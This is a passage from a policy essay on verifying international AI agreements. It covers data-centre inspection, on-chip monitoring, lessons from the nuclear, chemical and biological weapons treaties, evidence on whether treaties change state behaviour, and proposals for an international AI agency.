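*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how inspectors might check a data centre. It draws on published research and 18 expert interviews. To satisfy a suspicious rival, a state would have to prove that its declared models and outputs were produced as it claimed and that they pass the tests the agreement requires. It would also have to account for all the computing in its known data centres and show that it has no hidden ones. A state that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest of these checks, so the agreement is only as reliable as that check.

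Inspectors can check a declaration by repeating part of the work. The operator keeps a record of a training run, and the inspectors rerun selected pieces on a small set of computers that both sides trust. If the results match, the record of those pieces is probably accurate. Inspectors then use power meters and other sensors to estimate how much computing the data centre did in total. If the declared work explains only two-thirds of that total, the operator has to account for the rest. Inspectors can also use network taps, which copy the data passing between chips, and compare that data with the declaration.

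Whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies can also reveal cheating. All three have long been used in arms control and could be used for AI almost immediately. They are less reliable when a government needs only a few loyal accomplices to cheat.

For misuse, the most important limit of this work is that it deals with rules on thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a frontier model might be dangerous even when run on a small scale, and that a small model may be enough for narrow military purposes. Sensors could miss a small job because it falls within their margin of error, and it would involve too few people for whistleblowers to be a reliable check. The surveillance ministry's 60 to 600 chips would fall below the threshold for these rules, and an army's targeting software might too.

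Large-scale inspection could still reduce misuse indirectly. For example, governments could agree that no developer may widely release a model until it has passed a test of how much it would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. Inspectors could check that the developer tested the actual model, not a weaker one. The rule would do little once a developer had published a model's weights.

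Data centres hold model weights worth billions of dollars, the private data of millions of customers and, in some cases, state secrets, so inspectors would need ways to check a claim without copying the material behind it. Baker and colleagues propose that the parties jointly examine the monitoring equipment and that several of them approve any enforcement action it makes possible. Researchers have yet to build or stress-test many of these devices.

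The devices also would not find chips that a government never declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data that moves through a data centre, but does not cover undeclared chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) calls finding hidden facilities a critical challenge and considers whether heat, sound or cameras would reveal a data centre on the seabed. It is not clear that anyone could build one there large enough to train a frontier model. A gang or a ministry that only wants to run a model does not need an underwater data centre.

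### Chips that report their own workload

Inspectors would learn the most from monitoring built into the chip. Secure boot can make a chip start only with approved software, and that software could log the chip's work for inspectors to analyse confidentially. Some chips already have secure boot and related features for ordinary cybersecurity.

A developer could encrypt a model's weights so that only monitored chips could unlock them. Inspectors could then see every use of the model, even one lasting eight minutes, so this approach might detect small-scale misuse that sensors and interviews would miss. Baker and colleagues think network taps might do something similar.

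A chip designed to report to foreign inspectors would also be a powerful surveillance tool. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that people could misuse verification mechanisms. Governments would have to trust the chip's maker as well. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected "back doors" in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied building. Such suspicions would be much harder to dispel if the chip were designed to send information to foreign inspectors.

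According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), proposals for international control depend on mechanisms, such as metering inside the chip, that don't yet meet the standard governments would need. Countries might have to replace millions of chips whose security is too weak. Encryption also can't protect weights that a developer has already published, which anyone can run on older chips that have no monitoring.

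### Three weapons treaties

Governments have faced similar problems with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and they gave inspectors very different powers over each.

| Treaty | What inspectors can see | Who can punish a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force 1970 | Declared nuclear material and plants, and more places in countries that accept an extra protocol | The UN Security Council, after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reports a country to it |
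| Chemical Weapons Convention, in force 1997 | Declared weapons and chemical plants, and in principle any site at short notice | The member states, which can suspend a country's rights; the Security Council in serious cases |
| Biological Weapons Convention, in force 1975 | Nothing, because there are no inspectors | The Security Council, if a member complains to it |

IAEA inspectors measure stocks of uranium and plutonium, seal containers, install cameras and test dust for traces of undeclared nuclear work. A bomb needs kilograms of material that very few factories can make, so a careful count can reveal that some is missing. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* finds that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections; North Korea is the only country to have left the treaty.

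It is harder to say how much credit the treaty deserves, because many of its members may never have wanted a bomb. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes 13 quantitative studies of the question, which reached varied conclusions. The treaty also exempts the countries that already had nuclear weapons in 1967 from opening their weapons programmes to the IAEA. Any AI agreement acceptable to the United States and China would probably include a similar exemption.

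Iran shows the limits of nuclear inspections. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. The next day Israel began bombing the country's nuclear sites, and the United States later joined in. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites ever since. Nobody outside Iran knows what happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. Iran has also not let inspectors into another enrichment plant at Isfahan, which it declared last year, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

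The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)), but he can't force Iran to grant it. Before the war, detection had worked quite well, since inspectors had measured Iran's stockpile and reported its growth. Enforcement failed, and the bombing then ended most detection too.

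An AI agreement could usefully copy the sanctions mechanism that accompanied the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, provided the Security Council's permanent members accepted it at the start. When the Council lifted its sanctions on Iran, it arranged for them to return after a complaint unless it voted to keep them lifted. A veto could block that vote but not the return of sanctions, so Russia and China couldn't use theirs to protect Iran. The sanctions returned in September 2025, although Russia and China refuse to recognise them.

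The Chemical Weapons Convention offers the closest legal parallel to AI misuse, because it bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose. Chlorine, for example, can legally be used to clean water but not to kill soldiers. The treaty's inspectors visit declared weapons sites and also make routine visits to ordinary chemical plants. Their great success was verifying that more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons were destroyed, the last of them in the United States in July 2023.

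Syria is the clearest failure. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but its forces went on to use sarin and chlorine. Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN investigation into who was responsible. In 2018 the treaty's members voted by a large majority to let its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, identify those responsible, and the inspectorate later blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks. The members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. The penalty was mild, but the episode shows that a body in which no member has a veto can at least establish the facts. Members have never used their right to demand an inspection of any site at short notice.

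The Chemical Weapons Convention bans tear gas as a method of warfare but lets police use it for riot control. Governments negotiating a ban on AI misuse could easily make a similar exception, protecting soldiers but not protesters.

The Biological Weapons Convention is the least reassuring of the three. The Soviet Union helped to create it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. A success of similar size is hard to name. Few countries seem to have biological weapons today, but without inspections nobody can tell how much of that is due to the treaty.

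Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years drafting a system of inspections, which the United States rejected in 2001. The US government argued that inspectors would probably miss cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. AI companies and armies can make the same argument about data centres.

Biological weapons are the closest parallel to AI misuse. A small laboratory can make vaccines or weapons with much the same equipment, and a microbe can be grown from a tiny sample, just as a model can be copied any number of times from one downloaded file. Large training runs are more like uranium enrichment, with visible plants and scarce equipment, although *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* points out that computing power has many more peaceful uses than nuclear material does. Amodei's proposed ban on AI-made biological weapons would therefore combine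 two things that are very hard to inspect. AI is easier to monitor than biology in one respect, because providers can record every request to a model they host.

### Do treaties change what governments do?

In 2022 Steven Hoffman and co-authors published a review in *PNAS* of research on treaties' effects. They searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records, according to Hoffman's account in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, but only 82 gave enough detail to combine their results statistically. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

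The team sorted the treaties into six fields and converted the studies' results to a common statistical scale. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The team found no significant effect in the intended direction for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters or security.

Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only feature negotiators can choose that was associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, give financial sanctions and expulsion from a treaty's bodies as examples. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results. The team had included the comparison of enforcement mechanisms in a plan published beforehand, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, which makes it less likely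 that they went looking for a striking result afterwards. However, the plan counted "naming and shaming" as enforcement, while Poirier later defined enforcement more narrowly, in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, as a specific sanction or consequence imposed by a court, committee or other legal authority.

The review casts doubt on agreements that rely on governments to report on themselves, as the Council of Europe's AI convention largely does. It also suggests that inspectors may achieve little unless breaches are penalized. But inspectors could still be useful, because a court or committee can hardly punish a breach that nobody has detected.

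There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the review, which included no treaties about AI. Governments choose which treaties to join, and Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive ones may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic reward. A study may then find bad results among members even though the treaty didn't cause them. This could help explain the review's odd finding that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour. Failing to find an effect also doesn't prove there was none, particularly when studies measure things as different as trade flows and torture. Poirier and Hoffman themselves say that the quality and breadth of the evidence must improve.

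Treaties negotiated by fewer countries tended to have larger effects, which favours a coalition or a deal between the two powers over universal talks. Poirier thinks small groups may be more like-minded and feel more accountable to one another. Studies also found larger effects around signing than after a treaty came into force. Poirier suspects the attention and contact during negotiations matter more than the law that follows. Another possibility is that governments sign when they have already decided to change.

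### An international AI agency

These findings bear on the most ambitious proposal for governing AI, an international agency modelled on the IAEA. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes researcher Haydn Belfield's version, in which the agency would work alongside a secure-chip agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty offers its members help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for inspections. An AI agreement could similarly give poorer countries access to chips or models if they accepted checks on how they used them.

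Political support has grown in 2026. In September, a candidate for UN Secretary-General called for controls on AI like those on nuclear arms (AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026)). Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must do so again. Ahmet Üzümcü used to run the chemical weapons inspectorate, so he knows what such an agency can and can't do. On 24 November, Guterres asked the Security Council for common methods of verifying AI risks and a framework with "credible and independent oversight" (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). He did not specify an agency, and his advisory body had thought one might become necessary only if the risks grew more serious.

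Most governments can't test a frontier model themselves, which is a good practical argument for an agency. A shared body could employ the people and buy the equipment, and a country might trust its results more than those of a rival's safety institute. It could also start with limited powers, as the IAEA did. The IAEA opened in 1957, eleven years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its first inspections covered only particular projects. It gained wider powers later, some of them after inspectors discovered in 1991 that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme. An AI agency that already had trained staff could take on new duties quickly after a disaster, when governments might finally agree to them.

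Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told the Russian news site Lenta.ru in October that an IAEA for AI was unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control. Misuse is especially hard to control because using a model takes far less computing power than training one. An agency could watch the few dozen largest data centres in the world, but a gang needs only one chip for an afternoon to misuse a model. If the agency tried to detect this by reading users' conversations or building monitors into every chip, it would gain a power over private life that no nuclear inspector has had.

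The politics are also less favourable than in the 1960s. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty let them keep their own. The United States and China may both want to keep advanced AI from terrorists, but they are commercial rivals in AI, as the superpowers never were in enriched uranium. Inspectors might also take home the secrets of the companies they visited.

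The arguments for and against an agency are both persuasive because they mostly concern different tasks. The case for one is strongest for testing models before release and checking large data centres, while the case against is strongest for tracking individual uses, which no weapons inspectorate has had to do on anything like this scale.

Civil aviation may be a better model than nuclear power for governing misuse. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits whether each government supervises its own airlines properly, rather than inspecting every aircraft, and publishes results that other governments can act on. An AI agency could likewise audit whether governments make their providers keep records, check customers and report attacks. This would need no new kind of chip, and auditors could do most of it without seeing private conversations. However, they would have no provider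 to examine when a gang ran a downloaded model, and a ministry or army with its own system could refuse to let them in, as Iran has refused the IAEA.
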